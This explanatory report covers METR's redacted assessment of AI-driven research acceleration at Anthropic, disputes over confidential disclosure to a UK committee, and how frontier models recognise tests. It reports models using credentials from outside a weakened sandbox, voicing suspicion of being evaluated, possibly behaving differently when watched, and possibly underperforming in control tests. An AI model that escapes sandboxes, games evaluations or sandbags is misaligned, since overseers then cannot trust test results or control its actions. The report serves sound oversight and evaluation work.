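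METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. Both the 80% share and the doubling are uncertain enough that the real figure could be above or below 2.

#### A true statement in the August report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

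METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because although "less than two" may have been true, a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models.

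### What a reader can verify when the evidence is withheld

Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions, but it could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

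| Subject | What METR had | What a public reader has |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of unreleased models | Anthropic's benchmark records | METR's estimates and their ranges |
| Possible bottlenecks to faster progress | Internal data and analysis | The conclusion, without the analysis |
| Staff opinions | About fifteen interviews | Selected remarks and results |
| The August risk report | The private version | The public version and METR's comments on the difference |

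Readers can check METR's reasoning from the published figures. They can also see where a conclusion depends on hidden material, because METR marked those places and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Beyond that, they have to rely on METR's judgment. Seeing the hidden evidence does not settle the matter for everybody, since METR notes that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

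METR's record gives some reason to trust that judgment. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with only sixteen respondents. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample and had all given the same reassuring answer, up to 17% of staff could have disagreed. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

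Deeper access can also leave the public with less to read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review's publication but made no redactions. The November assessment had much better terms on paper, but most of its best evidence was redacted, probably because METR had seen much more sensitive material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

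#### The case for withholding it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong for some evidence. A full report on a biological safeguard would contain the prompts that got past it, which attackers could reuse if the report were published. Publishing the test questions would also let them leak into training data and make the next test unreliable.

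Anthropic justified the redactions in the METR assessment differently, telling METR that they were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If fast progress is itself dangerous, publishing the methods behind it would increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell from the redacted text which purpose a particular cut served. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

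Neither argument explains why a public body should not see the evidence in confidence. A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that reasons not to publish the report are not reasons to withhold it from a committee.

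Byrne's argument is stronger, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely and a committee may lack the staff to analyse training data. The Code of Practice already relies on confidential disclosure. Providers must give the AI Office unredacted model reports unless national security law requires redactions. California's law lets a developer redact what it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

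A developer that won't show the evidence to anyone else could at least publish a hash of the unredacted report. A court or regulator that obtained the report in 2028 could then confirm that nobody had changed it since the hash was published. Checking METR's interpretation would require a second evaluator with the same access.

Government testing has a similar weakness if the developer can decline it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. A minister stated in a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the institute continues to test the most capable models before release. Both can be true, since the institute did test a later Claude model, but a general statement that testing continues is not evidence about any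 particular model.

### Models that recognise a test

Relying on any of the test results described so far means assuming that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. An ordinary hiring tool cannot behave differently when tested, but a frontier model may infer that it is being tested from clues such as an email address that looks invented or a folder of "secret" passwords that is suspiciously easy to find.

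Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes results from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The model was tested in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, whose barriers Anthropic had deliberately weakened. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

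In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same tendency in a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

These figures weaken the evidence that the improvement from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real use, but they don't disprove it, because a model that suspects a test may still behave the same way. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent scenarios that tempt a model to use a password without permission. The model never does so, but in 960 of them it remarks that this may be a test. Counting all 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the rate of misuse is 0.3%. But if suspicion changes the model's behaviour, only the other 40 runs are informative about real use, and the upper bound rises to 7.2%.

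Even those 40 runs may make the model look better than it is, because it can treat a scenario as a test without mentioning this in its output. A developer could also train a model to stop remarking that it might be in a test. The number of runs with such remarks would fall and the test would look more realistic, but the developer would lose its best warning that something was wrong.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats everything around it as simulated may take risks that it would avoid in a real company's network. Test recognition therefore makes a result less certain, but doesn't show whether the result is too good or too bad.

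#### Evidence that helps

The easiest remedy is to report the results separately. If the model in the example had misused the password in 5 of the 960 runs with voiced suspicion and 2 of the other 40, the overall rate would be 0.7%, but the separate rates would be 0.5% and 5%. Two cases are not many, and the scenarios that arouse no suspicion may differ in other ways, but the gap would justify a larger test.

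Developers can also run each scenario twice, once as written and once with the signs of a test removed. They might replace the invented company with files from a real project, used with permission. If the model is less likely to identify the second version as a test but behaves the same in both, recognising a test probably has little effect on its behaviour. Removing the signs gets harder as models improve, because a better model needs fewer clues to identify a test.

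Another method is to find the internal activity that accompanies a model's suspicion of a test, suppress it and repeat the scenario. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said that misbehaviour sometimes increased when it did this. The method is promising because it does not depend on what the model writes, but suppressing this activity may change other things too, so the altered model is not quite the one on sale.

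Records from real use avoid the artificial setting of tests. A developer can have people check a random sample of logged agent sessions for actions that nobody authorised. If 3,000 independent sessions contain none, and the reviewers would have recognised one, the upper bound on the rate of such sessions is 0.1%. The disadvantage is that this evidence comes after release, although a developer can gather some earlier by letting its staff use the model under close supervision. The developer should also count how often the model's output expresses suspicion of being tested in real sessions, since a rate close to that in the tests would suggest that the tests are fairly realistic.

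Developers can test some safeguards without trusting the model. For example, they can instruct a model to steal a password, then measure how often the access controls stop it and how often the monitoring raises an alarm. Such a test does not show that the model is well behaved, but it can support a narrower claim, for instance that the controls stop at least 99% of attempts by a model of this ability. The model might not use its full ability during the test, which would make the controls look stronger than they are, so human attackers should try the same controls.
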